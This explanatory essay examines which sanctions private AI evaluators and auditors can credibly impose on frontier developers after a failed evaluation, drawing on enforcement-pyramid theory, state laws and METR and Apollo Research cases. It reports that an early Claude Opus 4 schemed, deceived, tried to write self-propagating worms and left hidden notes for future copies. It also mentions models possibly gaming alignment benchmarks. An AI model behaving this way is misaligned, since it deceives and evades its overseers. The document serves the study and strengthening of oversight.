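# What sanctions private AI evaluators can credibly impose when a model fails evaluation

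## What private AI evaluators do and what counts as a failed evaluation

A private AI evaluator is a company or non-profit that tests AI models or audits the companies that build them, and is independent of those companies. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and a few dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. The developer, the company that trains the model, normally gives the evaluator access by agreement, often pays for the work, and still decides whether to release the model.

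A failing verdict therefore changes what the developer does only if it leads to some unwelcome consequence, such as lost customers or a regulator's attention. Any such consequence is a sanction, and private evaluators have difficulty imposing sanctions because other people control most of them.

### The kinds of evaluator

Research organisations do much of the testing of models. METR, a non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can finish without help. Apollo Research tests for deception by putting a model in situations where misleading people would help it reach an assigned goal, and recording what it does.

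Assurance firms come out of accounting and cybersecurity and mostly audit companies. One example is Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that now sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), says in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators know model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and the evidence for them. Neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

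Certifiers check a product or a company against a written standard and issue a certificate when it passes. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Together with the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, it now offers AIUC-1 certification alongside SOC 2, the accountants' usual examination of how a service company protects data. Desai reports that the package includes quarterly retesting, so a certifier can sanction a company by withdrawing its certificate if it later fails. Legislators call a private evaluator that government designates or licenses an independent verification organization (IVO). California's SB 813 and some federal bills concern IVOs.

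### Testing a model and auditing its developer

A model test measures how one system behaves under stated conditions. The tester sets tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network or planning a synthesis, decides how much help the model gets and whether its safeguards are on, and scores the results. An audit examines the company. The auditor reads governance records, interviews staff, and checks how the company trains its models and who can access the model files. The auditor then compares the findings with what the company has promised or the law requires.

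*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for the wider inquiry. It has more than forty contributors, some of them from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, and several of these organisations would presumably do more business if the proposal succeeded. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside check on whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether the way it builds and runs its systems meets the standards that apply. The definition also requires that auditors can securely examine a good deal of the company's confidential material. The paper argues for looking beyond the model because risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance. A model that no customer has ever used can still do harm, for instance if someone steals it or if it misbehaves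 inside the company. The paper uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a test of one component as a verdict on the whole.

They also grade how much confidence an audit deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Near this end of the scale auditors lean heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly to the properties of a particular system.
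- AAL-2 brings more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-level risk. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

At the lower levels, a fail is stronger evidence than a pass. If a tester gets a model to do something dangerous, the model can do it, however limited the tester's access was. If the tester finds nothing, the company may have withheld the relevant version, or the tester may have run out of time. But a fail can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop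 holding. A developer can exploit this by patching the model after a bad result and claiming that the result describes an old system.

### What counts as a failure

Three different findings can count as a failed evaluation. The evaluator may find that the model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give expert-level help in making a pathogen. It may find that the safeguards are too weak, because testers can talk the model out of its refusals or get past the filters meant to catch misuse. Or it may find that the developer has broken its own safety framework (the document setting out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks) or has refused the evaluator access it needed.

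A capability finding alone usually calls for safeguards rather than a ban. The skill that lets a model find a hole in a network also helps the network's owner close it, so the danger depends on who can use the capability and what safeguards constrain them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations based on the results, and review whether those mitigations are adequate when they decide to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies mitigations and then decides whether to proceed.

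If a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), however, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so the capability finding becomes most of the case against release. The same holds when nobody knows a safeguard that works. Outside such cases, a failed evaluation in the strict sense is a finding that a model has a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, or that its developer broke binding safety rules or withheld necessary access.

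Refusal of access has to count as a failure, because otherwise a developer that expects a bad result would do best by keeping the evaluator out. Failures of conduct are also easier to establish than the others, at least when the evaluator has the documents. The evaluator can check records to see whether a company ran the tests its framework promised, but judging whether a safeguard is good enough involves predictions about attackers.

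### What makes a sanction credible

A sanction is credible when the evaluator can and would impose it, and it would cost the developer more than the developer gains by ignoring the finding. Suppose *G* is the developer's gain from ignoring the finding, *C* is the cost of the sanction to the developer, and *p* is the developer's estimate of the probability that the evaluator can and will impose it. A developer that cares only about money will act on the finding when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. A large penalty that the developer doesn't expect may therefore deter it less than a small, certain one.

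An evaluator's power has three sources: contract, market and law.

A contract covers whatever the developer has agreed to, which might be the evaluator's right to publish or the developer's duty to fix what the evaluator finds. At present, developers set the terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators typically get access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. An evaluator that gives up the right to publish loses the sanction that depends least on help from others.

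An evaluator has market power when customers, insurers or investors act on its verdict. The proposal recommends two steps that would increase this power. Governments would write auditing requirements into public procurement, and they would settle insurers' open requests about excluding AI risks from their policies. A statute can also give a verdict force by attaching a consequence to it, or at least by putting it before an official who can act.

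An evaluator may also be unwilling to be strict, because it often depends on the company it judges. A strict auditor can lose the client to a lenient one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that a credible audit market protects auditors who do the work properly from competitors who undercut them. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

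In discussing what should follow an adverse audit, the proposal's executive summary focuses on who learns of it. The company gets a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions. The auditor then reports its conclusions, reasoning and recommendations in full to the board, the executives and "in some cases, regulatory bodies", while outsiders may see only a summary or a redacted version. The executive summary also recommends a body with authority to revoke accreditation, but this applies to auditors who do poor work, not to developers who fail an audit. The consequences for the developer therefore depend on what the report's readers decide to do.

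### Who must be evaluated in December 2026

The broadest commitment to outside evaluation in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page document that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later lists include SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

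*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems identified in them.

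The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism either. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. A signatory that hires no auditor, or ignores the one it hires, breaks a promise but faces no penalty. The record of earlier voluntary codes is relevant to how far such a promise can be relied on.

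The September text also had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The dates also let a company hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor is to check.

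The auditor's job is also unclear. The accord asks for an assessment of whether the company's controls work, which is an audit of the company. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds closer to testing models. Desai points out that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. This gap is real, though Desai has an interest in raising it because Schellman sells accredited assessments.

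The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has a 120-day window that opened on 15 October, and that it has commissioned a report on AI risk whose topics include model control and accountability. This has not yet led to a federal audit requirement.

Three states have laws on frontier AI developers, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. The comparison below draws on a July 2026 client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

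| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

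As of December 2026, none of the three laws yet requires anyone to hire an outside auditor. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but Latham & Watkins classes this as a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as having gone a significant step further.

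The Illinois duty will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Suitable auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins expects that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires.

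The audit tests whether a developer complies with the Act, which requires developers to follow their own published frameworks. Breaking a commitment in the framework therefore breaks the law, so misconduct is the kind of failure that Illinois treats most firmly. The auditor must describe any material deviation and may recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

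Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and the penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. Even the smallest developer under the audit duty, with revenue of $500 million a year, takes in about $1.4 million a day and could pay the maximum fine for a first violation out of one day's sales. Under the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state from 2027 without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. A bad audit does not trigger this prohibition.

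## The theory of graduated sanctions

Illinois law has a small fine and a prohibition on operating, with little in between. The standard account of why an enforcer needs intermediate sanctions comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which Ayres and Braithwaite wrote about government agencies that oversee businesses such as nursing homes and coal mines. In their enforcement pyramid, the enforcer starts with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions only when milder ones fail. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, though critical of the pyramid, calls it arguably the most influential model of enforcement in recent years.

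### How the enforcement pyramid works

The example in the book has six levels. An inspector first tries to persuade the company, then sends a warning letter. If the company still doesn't comply, the agency seeks a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or suspension of the licence, and finally permanent loss of the licence. The drawing narrows towards the top because most enforcement should happen at the bottom. Other industries would need other levels, and Ayres and Braithwaite care more about the shape than about the particular levels.

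Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to start with persuasion, partly because it costs less than punishment. A mining inspectorate that prefers punishment will spend time in court when it should be inspecting mines. They also think that people comply for different reasons. In his fieldwork, Braithwaite often saw nursing homes agree to expensive changes in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, because the managers respected the law or thought the inspector was right. An inspector who treats such managers as cheats loses their goodwill, along with the tips that staff pass to inspectors they trust.

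However, a company that cares only about profit will exploit an enforcer that relies on persuasion alone. Drawing on his experience of American price controls in the Second World War, Chester Bowles estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

The political scientist John Scholz modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do better by cooperating than by fighting, though each can gain for a round by cheating. A strategy called tit for tat often does best in this game. The enforcer cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it until it cooperates again. The enforcer should therefore move back down the pyramid as soon as the company reforms. If punishment continued after that, the company would have less reason to reform.

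Ayres and Braithwaite also take up a suggestion from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who sees political life as a series of separate episodes. He suggests getting even within an episode and forgiving between episodes, while remembering what the other side did. Evaluations of successive models are episodes of this kind. An evaluator that had to publish a bad report on one model can still begin its work on the next with polite requests, while checking more carefully the kinds of claim that proved false last time.

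Mild sanctions have force because a severe one can follow. If a request can only be followed by another request, a company gains by stalling, because it postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Stalling no longer benefits the company when each refusal leads to a harsher sanction. But a severe sanction is of little use alone. An agency that can only take a television station off the air can't credibly threaten to do so over a minor breach, so it has no usable sanction for most breaches.

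There is little evidence that a harsher maximum sanction produces better compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite point to research on 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers, such as halting production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. They call these agencies "benign big guns", but acknowledge that the data could not show whether such agencies achieved more than the others. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later rejected the big gun as a general theory of social regulation, citing evidence that nonviolent resistance movements succeed about twice as often as armed ones. Armed resistance is very different from licensing companies, but the finding counts against assuming that a harsher threat always helps.

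Some enforcers rely on bluffing. The British water pollution inspectors whom Keith Hawkins studied had only trivial fines to threaten companies with, so they talked about the humiliation of appearing in court and made prosecution sound inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last long in the United States, where companies are quicker to litigate. An evaluator that threatens a large American developer should expect the developer's lawyers to find out which sanctions it can actually impose.

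### Self-written rules and private enforcers

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid for whole industries. The state first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them when the company does not. The state then moves to detailed government rules, at first with discretion over punishment and then without it. American AI policy is still near the bottom of this pyramid. The White House accord is self-regulation. Illinois comes close to enforced self-regulation, because the developer writes its own safety framework and the Attorney General can seek a penalty when the developer breaks it.

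Repeated, friendly dealings help an enforcer and a company trust each other, but they also make it easier for the company to capture the enforcer, meaning to win it over to the company's interests. Rotating staff reduces this risk but also weakens cooperation. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which gives public interest groups a recognised place in enforcement so that they can watch both the enforcer and the company. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) reports doubts about whom such groups would represent and whether their involvement would cause gridlock.

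In this model, a private AI evaluator is often in the regulator's position rather than the third party's. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays is exposed to capture, as the regulator is, so someone else needs to see its findings.

Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky's book on environmental policy, *Smart Regulation* (1998), went further by treating private bodies as enforcers with sanctions of their own. Gunningham and Sinclair's *Smart regulation* (2017) restates the theory, in which the enforcement pyramid has three sides: government, industry self-regulation, and third parties such as insurers, customers and campaign groups. Enforcement can escalate on one side or move from one side to another. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets the standards for certifying timber, uses only third-party sanctions, the harshest of which are consumer boycotts. The American nuclear industry's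 self-regulator, by contrast, had to turn to the government when a plant ignored it.

A government can also require disclosure and leave the punishment to others. Gunningham and Sinclair give the example of an inventory of toxic emissions, which insurers, investors and environmental groups can use against the worst polluters. The Illinois duty to publish a summary of each audit could work this way if customers and insurers act on the summaries. Gunningham and Sinclair warn that some pyramids lack upper levels and others lack middle ones, and they want governments to fill these gaps.

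### The pyramid of a private AI evaluator

An evaluator's pyramid might have seven levels. The table starts with the mildest.

| Level | What the evaluator holds | What it must borrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for corrections | The finding and the evidence for it | Nothing, though the developer may refuse |
| 2. Report to the board with a deadline | The report | A contract that gives it access to the board |
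| 3. Publish the finding | Its reputation for being right | The right to publish, if the contract restricts it |
| 4. Suspend or withdraw a certificate | The certificate, if it issues one | Customers or insurers who insist on the certificate |
| 5. Refer the failure to a public authority | The evidence | An authority with power to act, and permission to share confidential material |
| 6. Stop the release | Nothing | The developer's own release gate (a decision point the model must pass before deployment), a court or a statute |
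| 7. End the developer's permission to operate | Nothing | A government with a licensing power |

The evaluator can act entirely on its own only at the first level. From the second to the fifth, it can start the process but needs others either to permit the sanction or to make it effective. It has no role at the top two levels unless a contract or law gives it one. An organisation that tests models but issues no certificates also has no sanction available at the fourth level. If it has signed away the right to publish as well, its only step after writing to the board is to go to a public authority.

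The order of sanctions is not fixed either. A critical newspaper report may hurt a developer that is about to sell shares more than losing a certificate would. An evaluator should therefore work out how much each sanction would harm the developer before deciding which to threaten first.

Kolieb's *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* adds rewards to the enforcement pyramid and redraws it as a diamond. A certifier can reward good work with a certificate and then threaten to withdraw it, but a testing organisation that doesn't issue certificates needs a different reward.

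### The two conditions for a credible threat

The first condition is that the sanction's probability times its cost exceeds the developer's gain from releasing the model anyway:

*p* × *C* > *G*

When an evaluator depends on others to carry out a sanction, the probability that the sanction is imposed is *p* = *e* × *b*, where *e* is the probability that the evaluator acts and *b* is the probability that the others then do their part. The sanction can therefore be unlikely even when each step is fairly likely.

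The second condition concerns the evaluator, which must prefer carrying out the threat to letting the matter drop:

*R* > *F* + *A* + *L*

Here *R* is what the evaluator gains by acting, in reputation or in the security of its own licence. Its expected losses from acting are *F* in future fees, *A* in access to models and *L* in legal costs.

Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by releasing a model now instead of spending two months on better safeguards. The evaluator threatens to withdraw a certificate. If it does and the customers who care about the certificate leave, the developer loses $100 million. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator will act and a 60% chance that the customers will then leave. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $30 million, which is less than the $40 million gain, so the developer releases the model.

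If the evaluator acts, it expects to lose $2 million in future fees, $0.5 million worth of access and $0.5 million in legal costs, and to gain $1 million worth of reputation. Acting would therefore leave it $2 million worse off. A developer that knows this will lower its estimate of *e*.

| Invented case (*C* = $100 million, *G* = $40 million) | *e* | *b* | *p* × *C* | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
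| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | $30 million | Releases |
| Customers' contracts require the certificate | 0.5 | 0.9 | $45 million | Gives way |
| Same contracts, but the developer learns that the evaluator would lose by acting | 0.1 | 0.9 | $9 million | Releases |
| Original customers, but the evaluator would lose its own licence for hiding a failure | 0.9 | 0.6 | $54 million | Gives way |

In the last row, the threat to the evaluator's licence raises *R* from $1 million to, say, $4 million. This exceeds the $3 million the evaluator stands to lose, so it acts, and the developer raises *e* accordingly. Protecting the evaluator from loss could have the same effect. If the developer had to pay for several years of work in advance, and the law shielded honest findings from lawsuits, the expected losses might fall from $3 million to $0.9 million, just under the original $1 million gain in reputation.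 A cheaper remedy also helps. If better safeguards took two weeks and *G* fell to $10 million, the sanction at the starting point would be enough.

The first condition leaves out much of what motivates companies. After corporate scandals, executives told Braithwaite and Brent Fisse that they valued their company's reputation for its own sake, even when profits had not suffered, so *C* should include more than lost sales. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, also question the common assumption that higher penalties automatically deter more.

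Neither condition includes harm to the public. The developer and the evaluator each consider only their own losses, so a threat may be credible when a document is missing but not when a model helps people make a pathogen. Legal liability for the harm would lower what the developer expects to gain from the release, so the developer would take part of that harm into account.

### Criticisms and tests

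Baldwin and Black drew on fifty interviews with staff at Britain's environment and farming department, across seven areas of enforcement including fisheries and pesticides. They found that the pyramid leaves out a good deal, including that companies often respond more to competitors or industry habits than to regulators. This seems likely to be a serious problem with frontier AI. When a rival is about to release a similar model, *G* may be larger than any loss an evaluator could bring about.

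Braithwaite later adapted the theory to account for companies' different motives. Regulators still begin by talking, but their next step depends on the company. They negotiate further with willing companies, deter calculating ones, and remove the ability of incompetent or irrational ones to do harm, for instance by revoking a licence. Removing that ability is at the top of the pyramid, where a private evaluator has the least power.

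Baldwin and Black also note that the theory works best with one enforcer and one company. When several agencies share the work, as with the British rules on identifying cattle, companies may not know whose demands matter. A frontier developer may soon deal with several evaluators and several states, and it can choose to listen to the mildest. An enforcer may also find it hard to move back down the pyramid, because a harsh sanction can damage the relationship on which persuasion depends. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this, and it is one of their reasons for keeping punishment in the background.

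Karen Yeung, as Baldwin and Black report, objects that tit for tat is unfair because it bases punishment on how far a company cooperates and not on how much harm it does. A cooperative company may get a light penalty after causing widespread harm, while a stubborn one is punished heavily for something trivial. For dangerous AI models this is also a safety problem, since a cooperative developer's model can be as dangerous as an uncooperative developer's. An evaluator could reduce the problem by choosing where to start on the pyramid based on how serious the finding is, then moving up or down based on how far the developer cooperates.

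*The "Compliance" Trap* (Parker, 2006) examines what happens when an enforcer tries to make up for weak penalties. Parker studied the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's (ACCC) action against cartels between 1997 and 2003, using four major cases and interviews with officials, lawyers and business people. The fines were small compared with the cartels' estimated profits, which were more than twice the penalties in the electrical transformer case and more than fifty times the penalties in the fire protection case.

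Companies settled anyway. In the freight case, the ACCC opened by suggesting A$23 million and settled with the transport company TNT for A$6 million in a single afternoon. Company insiders said TNT settled because of bad publicity, legal bills and the distraction to managers. This is encouraging for private evaluators, because publicity and a demanding investigation are among the few burdens they can impose themselves.

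But many businesses thought the publicity unfair. Several chief executives publicly attacked the regulator, and businesses did not share its view that cartels were morally wrong. Parker calls this the compliance trap. If a regulator with little political support condemns companies in moral terms, they resent it and lobby to weaken it, but if it stays quiet, it changes nothing. She thinks only outside political support can free a regulator from the trap. She chose four cases that everyone considered successes, reasoning that a problem visible even there is probably widespread, but four cases can't show how often the trap occurs.

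A private evaluator is in a worse position than the ACCC was, because an offended developer can hire a different evaluator next time without having to lobby anyone.

*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) is the most direct test of the theory. Nielsen and Parker compared a tit-for-tat version with one based on restorative justice, which puts more weight on dialogue and repairing the harm. They measured how companies perceived a regulator's reactions, and its responses to their own reactions, throughout an investigation. The data come from a wider project, which combined interviews with a survey of nearly 1,000 larger Australian businesses, according to the University of Melbourne's *Related Projects* page.

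One study found little evidence that regulators used tit for tat in practice. Where they did, there was slight evidence that it changed companies' behaviour, but not their attitudes. The restorative version had clearer effects on attitudes but none of the expected effects on behaviour. These results leave the central claim largely untested, since regulators rarely did what the theory recommends. They also rely on companies' accounts of the regulator, which may differ from what it did.

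In *The Fels Effect*, another article from the same research, Parker and Nielsen found that fear of the ACCC somewhat influenced how businesses managed compliance. Businesses that saw the ACCC as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes, but only a minority saw it as responsive. On the *responsive regulation* page of his website, Braithwaite lists later studies that he considers evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. None of this research concerns private evaluators paid by the companies they judge.

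### When one release could be irreversible

Gunningham and Sinclair say that gradual escalation is wrong where there is a serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage, or where an enforcer has only one chance to influence the behaviour. Baldwin and Black agree that catastrophic risks may require an enforcer to go straight to the higher levels. They also note the contrary argument that persuasion should come first wherever possible, because people obey more willingly when they think the enforcer has treated them fairly.

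Publishing the weights of a dangerous model meets both of Gunningham and Sinclair's descriptions. The evaluator and the developer may deal with each other for years, but the developer can't take back the release. Tit for tat depends on the enforcer being able to respond in the next round, and by then the damage would already be possible.

Releases that the developer can reverse are less clear-cut. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, so later sanctions can still reduce the danger, but moving up the pyramid of sanctions takes time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a released model carries a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe each week, and that the evaluator needs eight weeks to get from its first request to a sanction that works. The chance of a catastrophe during those weeks is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. With published weights, the risk would continue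 after the eighth week.

Gradual escalation is still useful for problems that the evaluator and developer can settle well before a release, such as late documents, restricted access or a badly designed test, and for failures that do limited, repairable harm. For a model that could do irreversible damage, the evaluator needs to begin with a severe sanction, a hold on the release, and ease it as the developer produces evidence that its safeguards work. A mistaken finding would then delay a safe model, so the developer needs a quick way to challenge it. Private evaluators cannot impose a hold on their own, so a contract or law has to provide for it before testing begins.

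## Demanding corrections and publishing an adverse finding

An evaluator that finds a failure usually starts by asking the developer to correct it. The request has little force unless the evaluator can publish the finding if the developer refuses. The contract, agreed before testing begins, determines whether the evaluator can publish.

### From a bad result to a retest

The evaluator first has to confirm the result by repeating the test, checking that its own software didn't cause the score, and recording which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were on. Without that record, it can't answer a developer who says the finding describes an old version. The contract must therefore let the evaluator identify the exact version, keep its logs and have access for long enough to run the test again. The developer should also see a draft, because it can spot mistakes that an outsider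 can't. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic's comments led them to clarify some wording and improve part of their method, but did not change their conclusions.

The evaluator then reports privately, which gives the developer time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, about a week before the release, according to a forum comment by METR's Lucas Sato. The contract should name the recipients of such a report, including someone who isn't responsible for the launch, such as a board member. Developers will also want to know that the evaluator can keep a secret. METR's 2026 account of its confidentiality measures describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved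 know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

The evaluator's report should name a correction specific enough for both sides to tell whether the developer has made it. For example, it could ask the developer to bring the rate at which testers get past the filter below 1%, rather than just to "improve the safeguards." The contract should require the developer to reply in writing to each request, so that any refusal is on record.

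The correction also needs a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security holes in widely used software, normally gives the company responsible 90 days to fix a hole before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already using it. For an unreleased AI model, the deadline has to fall before the release, so the contract must require the developer to tell the evaluator the planned launch date and any changes to it. If a statute also sets a deadline for correction, the evaluator's should be earlier.

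When the developer says it has fixed the problem, the evaluator retests. Suppose testers got past a filter in 5% of attempts and the developer has agreed to bring the rate below 1%. The evaluator needs about 300 independent attempts without a success to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* attempts all failing would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. Twenty attempts would show very little, because an unimproved filter would stop all twenty about 36% of the time. Attackers also change their methods, so some of the attempts should use techniques the developer hasn't seen.

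The contract must provide for this second round of access and let the evaluator keep some of its test material secret. Otherwise the developer could train the model to pass the test without removing the danger. Training can have this effect even when the developer has no access to the evaluator's test. The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report on.

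If the deadline passes and the developer has done nothing, or the retest fails, the evaluator publishes.

### The right to publish

METR discloses a good deal about its terms, which have changed over time. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. For GPT-5, OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Sato says METR removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report, but that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone. Sato thinks the review was reasonable because METR did not intend the report as formal oversight.

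The pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR more freedom. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. However, each could redact its own non-public information, and could leave the pilot at any time before approving the use of that information. A company that expected a bad finding could therefore have withdrawn without the public knowing.

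A single developer's terms can also differ between reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic could veto publication of the October 2026 review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing material, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On 15 October, before either piece came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received this access and that Anthropic kept the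 authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

A veto can matter even when the developer doesn't use it. An evaluator that expects one may soften its draft, and readers can't see the sentences it decided not to write. To make publication a usable sanction, a contract would need to:

- let the evaluator publish its conclusions without approval, even if the developer ends the work early
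- give the developer a fixed number of days to comment, and limit redactions to listed kinds of sensitive information
- let the evaluator say what sort of material the developer removed and whether the conclusions depend on it
- let the evaluator disclose when the work began and ended.

The November terms clearly met most of the third requirement. The first requirement is the most important for an evaluator that expects to report adverse findings, because without it a developer could stop the report by ending the contract.

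### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for deception. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version internally or externally. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. Apollo saw the model try to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, but thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

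Anthropic did not release that version. Its own tests had shown similar behaviour, and it attributed much of this to the early model's tendency to follow almost any system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). It trained the model further, judged its fixes reasonably effective, and released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But it acknowledged in the system card that it had not repeated Apollo's tests on the final model.

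Anthropic corrected the model after an evaluator's private advice, but it is unclear how much the advice contributed, because Anthropic already knew about the problem. The lack of a retest is a more serious weakness. Anthropic had a plausible explanation for the behaviour and a remedy aimed at it, but nobody could say how the released model would have scored on the tests that had prompted the advice.

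Anthropic also controlled when the public learned of Apollo's advice. It released the system card with the model, so customers and journalists could not have pressured the company beforehand. The card did not specify whether Apollo could have published the advice over Anthropic's objection.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026

METR's 2026 reviews mostly concern Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe, so the correction METR asks for is often a better argument. METR's March 2026 review of the Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers two versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR published a review of each, and promised another if the final public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. This is a workable way to retest a document, because readers can compare the evaluator's opinions before and after the correction.

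METR's May 2026 review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and other evidence that might give earlier warning. METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations, but it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

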